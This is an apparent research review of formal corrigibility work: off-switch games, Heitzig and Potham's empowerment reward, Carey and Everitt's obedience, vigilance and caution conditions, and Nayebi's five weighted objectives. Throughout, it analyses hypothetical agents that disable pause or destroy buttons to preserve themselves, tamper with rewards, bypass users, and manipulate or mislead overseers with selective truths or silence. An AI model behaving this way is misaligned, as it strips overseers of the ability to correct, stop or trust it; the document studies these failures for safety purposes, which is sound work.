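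A weaker guarantee applies when the players share most of their reward but not all of it. If the private part of each player's reward is at most κ per step, then whenever the agent gains by switching to playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In a version of the experiment with separate costs, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound is 200. This is four times the penalty for an unsafe action, so the guarantee provides little protection.

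### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10 × 12 grid along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then placed lava at three points on those paths without retraining it. The simulated human recognised lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe action at random. During training on when to ask and oversee, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 iterations, while asking and overseeing fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%. With separate penalties of 0.05 for asking and 0.5 for overseeing, the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, again without violations.

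The second experiment uses 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a collection of test scenarios for AI assistants. In one task, a user is giving a party from 8 PM and wants the smart lock to admit everyone invited by email. The assistant has to decide who was invited and when their access should end. If it decides alone, it has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40 on the first decision and a 75% chance of the same penalty on the second. The reward for finishing the task is 30, so the expected value of never asking is 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3, and doing both at every step has an expected value of about −18. Overman and Bayati report a value of 21 for doing both only at the two risky decisions. Recalculating from their stated penalties and probabilities gives between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still the highest of the three.

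They trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the assistant and one as the human. Over ten runs, the average reward on 30 unseen tasks rose from about −20 to 8.4. The assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

The models had a favourable start because they already had instructions to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky, and both did so at about 85% of risky steps before training. They therefore started far from the equilibrium where nobody asks, and much of what they learned was to stop asking at safe steps. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep overseeing after a long run of safe requests.

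### Rewarding the human's power to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a reward that doesn't require the designer to list unsafe actions or the robot to learn what people want. The robot has a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have, but no beliefs about which goals they actually have. For every possible goal g, it calculates C(g), the discounted probability that the person reaches g. The person's power, in bits, is

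log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. With ζ = 2, the value they suggest, a goal with C = 0.5 counts a quarter as much as a certain one, so the robot has a reason to make outcomes reliable.

This reward can lead the robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot acts only after k matching answers in a row and otherwise starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per answer, the person's C is 0.891 for k = 1, 0.964 for k = 2 and 0.958 for k = 3. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once, because the delay from more questions would outweigh the benefit of preventing more errors.

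### A pause button and a destroy button

Let N be the sum inside the logarithm, the effective number of goals within reach. With one human and the simplest treatment of uncertainty, the robot maximises the expected discounted total of −N^α, where α is negative. If α = −1, the robot's reward at each step is −1/N.

The robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and while it is active it can disable either or both. The human can reach y goals with its help and x without it. Each working button adds one goal, because the human might want to use it:

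| State | Goals within reach |
|---|---|
| Active, both buttons disabled | y |
| Active, only the pause button working | y + 1 |
| Active, both working | y + 2 |
| Paused, only the pause button working | x + 1 |
| Paused, both working | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x, for ever |

At each step, the human chooses "paused" with probability p and "destroyed" with probability q, if the buttons allow it, and otherwise has the robot run. These probabilities are the same whether the robot is currently running or paused. Nothing brings back a destroyed robot. An active robot expects the following total costs:

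- Both disabled: (1/y) / (1 − γ)
- Only pause working: [(1 − γp)/(y + 1) + γp/(x + 1)] / (1 − γ)
- Both working: [(1 − γp)/(y + 2) + γp/(x + 2) + γq/((1 − γ)x)] / (1 − γ + γq)

With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| p | q | Both disabled | Only pause | Both working | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 | Keeps both buttons |
| 5% | 1% | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.048 | Disables the destroy button |
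| 20% | 1% | 1.000 | 1.012 | 1.056 | Disables both |

When x and y are large and d = y − x is comparatively small, two inequalities approximate the choice. The pause button is worth keeping if

γpd < 1,

and, if so, the destroy button is worth keeping too if

γq(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ.

A working pause button adds one goal but removes d goals for a fraction p of the time. A working destroy button also adds one goal, but pressing it removes d goals permanently. With d = 10 and p = 5%, the left side of the first inequality is 0.495, so the pause button stays on. The second inequality becomes 10.4q < 0.01, which limits q to about 0.1%. Under the full formulas, the limits are 9.2% for p and 0.086% for q, or one destruction in about 1,200 steps.

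A more patient robot tolerates even less risk of destruction. At γ = 0.999, the limit on q falls to about one in 12,000 steps, while the limit on p hardly changes. A more useful robot is also harder to switch off. If the human can reach only 50 goals without the robot instead of 90, the robot disables the pause button once p exceeds about 1%.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give thresholds for an earlier version of the example, also with y = 100 and γ = 0.99. When p is 1% and q is 0.1%, both buttons stay on only if x is at least about 92, which agrees with the formulas above. When p and q are both 1%, they find that the robot disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, but the formulas give a limit of about 49, so resistance to pausing is less exceptional than they suggest.

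The 2026 paper describes x and y as bits, but the formulas in its proof fit numbers of goals, which the 2025 paper uses. If 100 and 90 were bits, losing the robot's help would reduce the number of goals about a thousandfold, and the robot would disable the pause button once p exceeded about 0.1%.

In most of the cases they consider, Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to accept being paused but to prevent its own destruction. They leave open whether preventing its destruction is undesirable, since the robot does so only when this increases human power by the robot's measure. This behavior does violate the requirement of Soares and colleagues that an agent have no incentive to prevent shutdown.

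The robot keeps the pause button because the human might want to press it, not because the human might know something it doesn't. If it recognised that people could reach clearly more goals without it, it would keep both buttons. But if it wrongly believes it is helping, it may disable the destroy button when people need it. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small probability that it will become corrupted and start to reduce human power. This should make a destroy button more valuable to it, but they don't rework the example with that assumption.

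## What the human must do for shutdown to protect them

Most of the theorems so far give conditions under which an agent leaves a decision to a human, but this deference doesn't guarantee that the human is better off. An agent can obey every shutdown order and still do harm if the human doesn't give the order when it is needed, or if shutting down is itself harmful. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt work out what else must be true for shutdown to protect the human.

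They use a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects. The central chain is:

agent's first action → human's request → agent's second action → shutdown → human's utility

The first action covers everything the agent does before the human decides, including what it tells them. In the second, the agent chooses whether to obey. Shutdown is a separate step because an agent may try to obey and fail, for example because it has already built helpers that keep running. The model allows any pattern of human behaviour, whereas the off-switch game assumes a human who is rational or errs in a particular way.

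### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write U for the human's utility and U_off for what it would have been if the agent had shut down at the end of the chain. Let i be the information the human has when deciding whether to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- Obedience: a request always leads to shutdown, so Pr(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | i] < E[U_off | i]. They may also request it when it isn't needed.
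- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0, so shutting down does no harm on average.

The "do" means the agent must be ready to obey even requests the human would never make in practice. A weaker version of obedience covers only requests that actually occur. Zero utility is a neutral level, and a natural choice for it is the utility the human would have had if someone had shut the agent down at the start. A policy then has net benefit if E[U] ≥ 0.

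An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour leaves the human vigilant. This depends on both the agent and the human, so the same agent may be instructable with an attentive expert but not with a distracted one.

The proof that instructability gives net benefit has four steps:

1. If the human requests shutdown, the agent obeys, so U = U_off.
2. If the human doesn't request shutdown, vigilance implies that E[U | i] ≥ E[U_off | i], because otherwise they would have requested it.
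3. So whatever the human knows, they expect at least as much as from shutdown. Shutdown comes after the request and cannot change how likely each i was, so averaging over i gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off].
4. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, and therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

The proof uses only requests that actually occur, so the weaker version of obedience is enough.

### Removing one condition at a time

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Suppose that talking to it is worth 1 to half of its users and −3 to the other half, that users know which half they are in, and that shutdown is normally worth 0. The table shows what happens when all three conditions hold and when one of them fails:

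| | Users who benefit | Users it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | Keep talking: 1 | Ask it to stop, and it does: 0 | 0.5 |
| No obedience | Keep talking: 1 | Ask it to stop, and it opens a new window: −3 | −1 |
| No vigilance | Keep talking: 1 | Let it talk them out of leaving: −3 | −1 |
| No caution | Keep talking: 1 | Stay because leaving now costs 4: −3 | −1 |

In the last row, the chatbot has made itself indispensable, perhaps by becoming the only place where users keep their medical records. It would still stop if anyone asked. But stopping is now worth −4, so even a vigilant user lets it keep running, which is worth −3.

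Instructability doesn't rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the total effect is good. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't try to manipulate anyone, which is a condition on its intentions. Carey and Everitt define instructability by behaviour alone, partly because this is easier to test.

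### Shutting down without being told

Instructability requires constant supervision. As an alternative, Carey and Everitt define an agent as shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human's information makes shutdown the better choice, whether or not the human asks. Every instructable agent is also shutdown aligned. A shutdown-aligned agent that is cautious has net benefit. The proof is the same, except that it doesn't involve a request from the human.

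An aligned agent can nevertheless be disobedient. Suppose the chatbot manipulates all its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops for exactly the users it would harm, so the average is again 0.5. Suppose users then come to care only about being obeyed, with a utility of 1 if the chatbot follows their instruction and −1 if it doesn't. The inverting chatbot scores −1. A chatbot that is always off scores 0, since half the users ask it to be off, and an honest, obedient chatbot scores 1.

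Alexander Turner had suggested that the point of corrigibility is to prevent this kind of failure, in which the agent leaves people worse off than shutdown would once their goals change. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent avoids this failure exactly when it is obedient and leaves the human vigilant. This result covers every change in the human's goals and behaviour that preserves vigilance. Full obedience is necessary because, if the agent would disobey in even one hypothetical case, some change in the human's goals and behaviour makes that disobedience arbitrarily harmful.

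They also argue that an agent that is unsure what the human wants can often be shutdown aligned only by letting the human decide and then obeying. The idea is plausible, but their theorem, as stated, covers only cases where the human never asks for shutdown. It assumes that if the human might ever request shutdown or fail to be vigilant, then shutdown might be the better choice whatever the agent has observed. An aligned agent would then have to shut down every time, which another condition of the theorem excludes. A natural repair is to apply the first assumption to each observation separately. The agent may then continue only if what it has observed rules out both a shutdown request and a lapse of vigilance.

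### When learning the human's goals is enough

By Proposition 18 of Carey and Everitt, an agent that learns the human's goals by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. It knows the human's goals from what it has observed.
2. It controls whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from the human's goals, it observes everything that the human's request depends on.

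If the first and fourth conditions hold, the agent can work out whether the human's information favours shutdown. Because it maximises the human's utility and controls its own shutdown, it shuts down when that is better. The third condition is unnecessary here, though the published proof uses it to infer from a request that shutdown is better.

The first and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet. The first requires complete knowledge of someone's goals, whereas in the off-switch game the agent defers because it is uncertain about them. The fourth fails whenever the human has relevant private information, as the user does in the File Deletion Game. The second can fail if the agent has delegated work to systems it cannot stop, and the third excludes people who press the button as a precaution.

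An agent that relies on its own model of the human can do harm when the model is wrong. If the chatbot's users turn out to be immune to its manipulation, they ask for what is good for them, but it does the opposite and gets an average of −1.5. An honest, obedient chatbot gets 0.5 whether or not its users are easy to manipulate. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case, in which a CIRL agent chooses a policy based on which of two models of the human it thinks is more likely.

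### What the other algorithms guarantee

The paper compares CIRL with two indifference methods and a new algorithm:

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Instructable, with weak obedience | The agent's preferred first actions leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey; shutdown is never harmful on average |
| Causal indifference | Fully instructable | The agent's preferred policies are cautious and leave the human vigilant; obedience is possible |
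| CIRL | Shutdown aligned | The four conditions above |
| Constrained optimisation | Fully instructable | The designer can calculate obedience, vigilance and caution for every policy; some policy satisfies all three |

Carey and Everitt show why the indifference methods must assume vigilance by describing an agent that earns a small reward for manipulating its operator. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the reward, because neither counts the manipulation's effect on the operator's request. They then obey an operator who sometimes fails to request shutdown when it is needed.

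The new algorithm, constrained optimisation, maximises any given reward but considers only policies that satisfy the three conditions, so its guarantee follows from the definition. However, checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and present the conditions as a target for methods that need less information. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects.

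Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but the agent still needs to know what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had handed its work to other agents. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and return control to people responsibly.

### Neither property implies the other

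In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves with two examples that corrigibility and net benefit are independent. Both use an off-switch game with a single decision, in which the agent can also send a message:

| | Plan goes ahead | Shutdown | Human | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible but harmful | −2 | −1 | Approves everything | Tells the truth and waits | −2 |
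| Beneficial but not corrigible | ε > 0 | 0 | Has no say | Disables the switch and acts | ε |

The first agent meets every requirement of Soares and colleagues that applies to a single decision. The second agent violates those requirements but still brings a gain, because the plan happens to be good in every state.

By Carey and Everitt's definitions, vigilance fails in the first example because the human approves a plan worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1, and caution fails because shutdown is worth less than zero. But a human who approves everything can end up with less than zero even when caution holds. For example, adding 1 to both payoffs makes the plan worth −1 and shutdown worth 0, which satisfies caution, but this human still approves the plan. A vigilant human would get 0.

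Nayebi then derives net benefit for an agent with five weighted objectives by assuming vigilance and caution, and calls the vigilance assumptions "mild".

### Vigilance when the agent controls the information

Vigilance is demanding because E[U | i] depends on the agent's actual policy, including what it chooses to reveal. The human must respond correctly to what they know, given how the agent selected it. Someone who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always ordering shutdown, but then the agent is useless. Carey and Everitt note that a human who knows more about what the agent will do can be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

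Suppose now that only the chatbot can tell in advance which users it will harm. Users know how often it warns people, and they let it continue if they expect to lose nothing:

| The chatbot warns | A vigilant user | Share who keep talking | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone it would harm | Stops if warned | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds of them | Stops if warned | 2/3 | 0 |
| Nobody | Always stops | 0 | 0 |

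In the second row, three quarters of the users who hear no warning will benefit and one quarter will suffer, so their expected benefit is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0, and a vigilant user may carry on. A chatbot that maximizes conversation would choose this policy, because no other way of selecting warnings keeps more vigilant users talking. It is obedient and cautious and never says anything false, but on average its users are no better off than if it had been off from the start. Net benefit therefore holds with no margin, and one user in six suffers a loss of 3 that a warning would have prevented.

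Truthfulness alone doesn't solve this problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* notes in its proof that a true message can leave out something crucial. An agent can also reduce what people see for themselves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if it leaves the human with a less informative observation than another available action would. In one of the examples from Garber and colleagues, even an agent that shares the human's goals would have a reason to do this.

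If users don't know how often the chatbot stays silent, they may take silence to mean that they are safe. A chatbot that warns nobody then keeps all its users, and the average falls to −1. These users act reasonably given their beliefs about the chatbot, but they are not vigilant, because those beliefs are wrong.

Shutdown can still be beneficial on average if humans occasionally lapse. If the chatbot warns everyone it would harm but a fraction m of them miss the warning, the average is 0.5 − 1.5m, which stays positive until m reaches one third. If the harm is 300 instead of 3, the limit falls to one in 300. The general theorem requires vigilance with certainty because it sets no limit on how bad a missed case could be, and Carey and Everitt expect that some existing methods will not meet that standard.

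To help the human, they suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, developers could train the agent to explain its plan's consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies. Lie detection wouldn't help against the chatbot that warns two thirds of the users it would harm, since it doesn't lie. Debate might help if another adviser had the missing information and a reason to reveal it. Carey (2024) writes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

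## Five weighted objectives in a single decision

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes the most direct approach to making an agent honest with its overseer, which is to reward it for honesty. The agent also earns reward for waiting, leaving the off switch as it is, and keeping its other effects small. The weights on these rewards are meant to be large enough that the agent's ordinary task can never outweigh them. The abstract describes the result as a complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game.

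### An impossibility result for single rewards

Nayebi begins with a negative result, Proposition 1. It states that no single reward can make an agent meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues throughout a certain class of environments. Each environment is a finite POMDP with three special features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 for ever.
- It can tamper with its reward, which from then on pays a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
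- Some states are catastrophic for people but pay the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi's proof covers the features one at a time. Suppose γ is 0.9, ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, and tampering gives 3 per step. Switching off has a value of 0, so the agent stays on whenever it expects a positive total reward from running. Tampering has a value of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while ordinary work has a value of at most 10, so the agent tampers. For the catastrophes, Nayebi adds a state that gives half the tampering reward, here 1.5 per step, and that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. This is more than any ordinary state gives, so a patient agent goes through the catastrophe to reach it.

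The first and third parts of this proof are weak. The model contains no human and no button, and an agent that stays on when nobody has asked it to shut down violates none of the five requirements. The example of an agent that gives up reward to block its button makes the point better. The third part conflicts with the second, because an agent that can get 30 by tampering has no reason to go through a catastrophe for 15. The new state also raises the highest ordinary reward to 1.5, so tampering would have to yield more than 3 for the environment to stay in the class.

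The tampering argument is enough to show that the agent abandons its original goal. It assumes the agent values the rewards it will receive after tampering, whereas an agent that judged the future by its current reward function would gain nothing from them. Holtman needed a separate condition to rule out this kind of incentive. Proposition 1 also fixes the reward for being off at 0, which excludes the compensation that utility indifference relies on.

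Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five scores. In the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, he replies that the gaps between the weights make the first four scores strictly dominate the task reward, so the agent avoids the impossibility result.

But the proof of Proposition 1 doesn't depend on how a reward is put together. With the weights worked out below, the sum can't exceed 57. An action that replaced the sum with 115 at every later step would attract this agent just as the payment of 3 attracted the other agent. The proof doesn't apply to Nayebi's positive result, Theorem 1, because its game ends after one decision and offers no such action. The workshop version adds a penalty for changing the agent's objectives or weights. This deters an agent that judges the change by its present objectives,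 but Proposition 1's tampering wouldn't have tempted that agent even without the penalty.

### The five objectives

The game is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues with one addition, that the agent can send the human a message along with its move. The agent acts (which also disables the switch), waits or switches itself off, and then receives five scores:

| Objective | Score | Range |
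|---|---|---|
| U₁, waiting | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | −1 or 1 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of other quantities | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | The plan's value if it goes ahead, the value of shutdown if it doesn't | −B to B |

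The agent maximises the expected value of

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where all the weights are positive and each is larger than the next.

For truthfulness, Nayebi assumes a finite formal language whose basic statements describe the hidden state of the world, S, and the agent's observation, O. For example, "the code is legacy code" describes S and "my scan found legacy code" describes O, while a promise to stop when asked describes neither. Every sentence has a truth set, which contains the combinations of S and O that make it true. U₃ is +1 if the actual combination is in the truth set of every sentence the agent sends.

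The impact penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020. The designer chooses k quantities between 0 and 1, such as whether the power supply works. Let b₀ be the agent's belief about the next state if it did nothing, and b′ its belief after its own move and the human's reply. Writing uᵢ for the i-th quantity,

U₄ = −(1/k) Σ | E[uᵢ under b₀] − E[uᵢ under b′] |.

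Suppose the list contains the power supply and a door lock. If the probability that the power works falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the lock is unaffected, the penalty is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, so U₄ is −0.1. The score for switch access is calculated the same way, using only whether the switch works.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, b₀ was the agent's current belief. This penalized the agent for changes that would have happened without it, such as nightfall. The workshop version fixes this by setting b₀ to the belief after one step in which the agent does nothing. Nayebi writes that the proofs do not depend on a particular list of quantities.

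### The gaps between the weights

Theorem 1 requires three gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

Here c is the non-zero value of U₄ closest to zero, so |c| is the smallest impact penalty the agent can incur. According to the theorem, if the gaps hold, an agent following any optimal policy always waits, leaves switch access unchanged, sends only true messages, has zero impact and otherwise does as well as it can at its task. Nayebi equates these five properties with all of the requirements of Soares and colleagues except the one about subagents and successors, which has no role in a single decision.

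Suitable weights are easy to find by working upwards from the task. If B = 1, |c| = 0.1 and α₅ = 1, the third gap requires α₄ to be above 20, so α₄ can be 21. The weights must increase up the list, so α₃ must be at least 22 and α₂ at least 23. The second gap requires α₃ to be above 10.5 + 1 = 11.5, so 22 is enough. The first requires α₁ to be above 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5, so α₁ can be 34. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are the smallest whole numbers that satisfy the theorem when the task has weight 1.

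The weights grow quickly if the agent can have very small impacts. With |c| = 0.001, α₄ has to be 2,001 and α₁ has to be 3,004. Nayebi's workshop version suggests two ways to avoid this. The first is to round every penalty up to the next multiple of, for example, 0.1. An impact of 0.001 then counts as 0.1, and a weight of 21 is again enough. The second is to ignore impacts up to some tolerance and penalize only the excess. This doesn't restore the gap by itself, because the penalty for an impact 0.001 above the tolerance is 21 × 0.001 = 0.021, while the task can bring a gain of up to 2.

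### The proof

Each step except the second and the last shows that removing some fault from a policy raises its score, so a policy with that fault can't be optimal.

1. **Waiting.** Suppose the agent sometimes acts or switches itself off, and replace those moves with waiting. Waiting scores at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, and the alternatives score at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. The difference is 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which the first gap makes positive. With the weights above it is 68 − 44 − 21 − 2 = 1.
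2. **Switch access.** The agent now always waits. Waiting doesn't disable the switch, so U₂ = 0.
3. **Truthfulness.** Replace every false sentence with a true one or with nothing. The new message scores at least α₁ + α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, and the false one scored at most α₁ − α₃ + Bα₅. The difference is 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 44 − 21 − 2 = 21, which the second gap makes positive.
4. **Low impact.** Replace every true message that leads to some impact with a true message that leads to none. This gains at least |c|α₄ and loses at most 2Bα₅ on the task, so the net gain is at least 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. The third gap makes it positive.
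5. **Task.** The first four scores are now fixed. The agent chooses, from the messages still allowed, the message m that maximises the expected value of

   Pr(approval given m) × value of the plan + Pr(refusal given m) × value of shutdown.

The first gap is larger than the proof requires. Step 1 changes the agent's move but not its message, so the truthfulness score doesn't change and α₃ cancels. α₁ therefore only has to exceed α₄/2 + Bα₅, which is 11.5 in the example. With α₁ = 34, the agent prefers waiting by at least 45 rather than 1.

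### Paying the agent to wait

The agent waits because the designer rewards it for waiting. Waiting scores 34 and either alternative scores −34, so the theorem's first claim amounts to showing that the other terms in the sum can't make up a difference of 68. The other safety objectives aren't needed for this, since an agent with only its ordinary task reward and a bonus larger than 2B for waiting would also wait every time.

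This removes the difficulties that private information caused. In the File Deletion Game, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives B = 1. An assistant that has legacy code and waits in silence then expects −0.1, because the user approves only on version 2.0, where the code fails. It expects 0.2 if it runs the code without asking. This gain of 0.3 was enough to make the assistant bypass the user in the original game, but it is negligible next to 68. Giving the human more information, or the agent less, can't change the outcome either.

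In the same game, waiting earns a higher payoff than any policy without messages if the assistant reports its type of code and the user takes the report into account.

In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi emphasised that this policy is optimal whatever the human's policy is. In the basic off-switch game, the uncertain agent stopped asking when the human erred more than 44% of the time. Nayebi's agent, with weights adjusted to the larger payoffs, would ask even a human who was always wrong, for an expected payoff of −4.8 instead of the 1.2 it could get by acting. A designer who distrusts the agent's judgement may want this, but then nobody can tell from the agent's deference whether the human supervises it well.

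The theorem also answers one of the old objections to penalties. Soares and colleagues' agent could find a task whose reward exceeded the penalty for blocking shutdown, but here B limits the reward for any task. That limit has to hold in practice. If a bug gave some plan a reward of 200 instead of at most 1, the agent would carry it out without asking a human who would refuse.

Their other objection still applies. The agent has as much reason as before to finish its task without the human's interference, as long as its action counts as waiting. In the game it has only three possible moves, so it can't find a loophole. Outside the game, it might send a request that takes effect unless the human objects within a second, and whether this counts as waiting depends on how carefully the designer has defined the term. The agent's obedience also comes from the rules of the game, which give it no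 further move after a refusal.

### The weight that does no work

The weight on switch access, α₂, appears in none of the three gaps. Under Step 2's assumption that waiting leaves the switch intact, the second objective never affects the choice between waiting policies. The proof would still hold if α₂ were 0.

In the July 2025 version, U₂ is zero for every move, including the one that disables the switch. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as the states the agent reaches by switching itself off or by waiting and being refused. He counts the switch as working if waiting and being refused leads to a shutdown state, which is true by definition. The workshop version defines a shutdown state as one in which the agent is off, so a broken switch can now affect U₂.

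With the new definition, the assumption in step 2 can fail. Suppose the agent proposes to rewire a building and the work would disconnect the off switch. The agent waits, the human approves, and the switch stops working. Waiting is still optimal because its worst case is better than the best case for acting by 68 − 23 − 21 − 2 = 22. But U₂ is now −1, contrary to the theorem's second claim. If saying "the work will disconnect the switch" would make the human refuse, the agent has a reason to say it and prevent this outcome.

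Now suppose that only a false statement would make the human refuse. Lying lowers α₃U₃ from 22 to −22, a loss of 44, while losing the switch means a loss of 23. The agent therefore tells the truth and loses the switch, even if an impact penalty of 0.1 and the largest possible difference in task value both favor lying. But switch access ranks above truthfulness, so under a true lexicographic order the agent would lie to save the switch. The weights in the example satisfy every condition of the theorem but don't produce the order the paper attributes to them.

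An agent can also get a full score on U₂ when the switch never worked, because U₂ measures change and leaving a broken switch broken changes nothing. The workshop version makes the same observation about its impact penalty, since there is no change to penalise if the human can't reach the switch to begin with. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to repair or report such faults.

### Silence and honest mistakes

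An empty message contains no false sentence, so an agent that says nothing gets the full score for truthfulness. U₃ can stop the agent from lying about a fault, but any reason to mention the fault has to come from the task.

The proof's treatment of mistakes is a more serious problem. A sentence's truth depends on the hidden state, but the agent sees only its observation. Step 3 requires the agent to replace the false sentences and keep the true ones, which it cannot do if it doesn't know which are which.

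Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a folder is a duplicate. Deleting it is worth 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and keeping it is worth 0. The user approves only after a flat statement that the folder is a duplicate, and refuses if the assistant is silent or merely reports what its scan found. Leaving out the 34 for waiting, which is the same in every case:

| The assistant sends | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
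|---|---|---|---|
| "This folder is a duplicate" | 22 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 21.56 | 0.98 | 22.54 |
| "My scan found a duplicate" | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Nothing | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The optimal policy is to make the flat statement, which is false 1% of the time. This contradicts the theorem's claim that every message is true. The assistant makes the statement whenever its doubt is below 1 in 46, or about 2.2%. Raising α₃ lowers this threshold, but no finite weight brings it to zero. Under a true lexicographic order, which a later section represents with infinitely large weights, the assistant would never make a statement it doubted at all.

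A gap between weights can replace a strict ranking when the agent knows for certain whether it is committing a fault. The agent always knows whether it is waiting, so a fault there lowers its expected utility by the full 68. Stating a sentence that is probably true lowers expected utility by only a small fraction of 44, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh.

The all-or-nothing score also discourages long reports. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a report of n sentences lowers the expected truthfulness score by 44 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 1.73 for four sentences and 2.16 for five. Completing the task can add at most 2, so the agent never writes more than four such sentences, even if the human badly needs a fifth.

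The designer can fix step 3 by scoring a sentence by whether it follows from what the agent has observed. The agent then always knows its score in advance, so it can replace exactly the sentences that would count as false. The assistant would say what its scan found and lose nothing if the scan was wrong. But it would have to give up the flat statement, so the user in the example would keep a folder that is almost certainly a duplicate.

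### Choosing which truths to tell

Once the agent always waits, it can pursue its task only by choosing what to say. When the task score is the human's utility, this helps the human, as with the assistant that names its type of code. But apart from the bound B, the theorem places no condition on the task. If the earlier chatbot's task is to prolong conversation, it could ask every user for permission to continue and never warn the ones it harms. This would satisfy the first three objectives, but users who trusted its silence would be worse off on average.

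The agent can also mislead people with true statements. Nayebi responds in the workshop version that the impact penalty blocks such statements when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. For example, an assistant that wants to free disk space could truthfully say that nobody has opened a certain folder for a year, but the folder contains the only copy of the user's thesis. Suppose one of the ten quantities on the designer's list is whether the thesis is recoverable. If the user approves the deletion, this quantity falls from 1 to 0, the penalty is 0.1, and the agent loses 2.1, which is more than it can gain from the task.

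The reply works in this case, but the 2.1 penalty is for the deletion, and it would be the same if the user knew exactly what was in the folder and wanted it gone. The agent receives no penalty for a true but misleading statement that leads to harm not recorded in the list, or for one that makes the human refuse a good plan.

The workshop version adds a quantity meant to protect the human's decision itself: the highest probability, over all the ways the environment might behave, that the agent will be off within k steps if it does nothing. Nayebi writes that any change the agent causes in the probability of a press then counts as impact. But this maximum measures only whether the human could press the switch, so it stays the same if the agent misleads them into not pressing. Using the actual probability of a press instead would extend the penalty to persuasion, but would also penalize an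 honest warning that makes the human press.

### Whether zero impact is possible

Step 4 assumes that the agent can always find a true message that leads to zero impact. But the agent calculates its impact from its belief after the human's reply. If the reply is yes, that belief includes the effects of the plan, and useful plans usually change something, so the impact is usually not zero.

Suppose an agent proposes to paint a fence, which is worth 1 to the user. One of the ten quantities on the list is whether the fence is bare wood, so painting it incurs a penalty of 0.1. The paint is harmless, but the user would call off the job if told that some paints give off toxic fumes.

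| The agent says | The user | Waiting and truthfulness | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approves | 56 | −2.1 | 1 | 54.9 |
| "Some paints give off toxic fumes" | Refuses | 56 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

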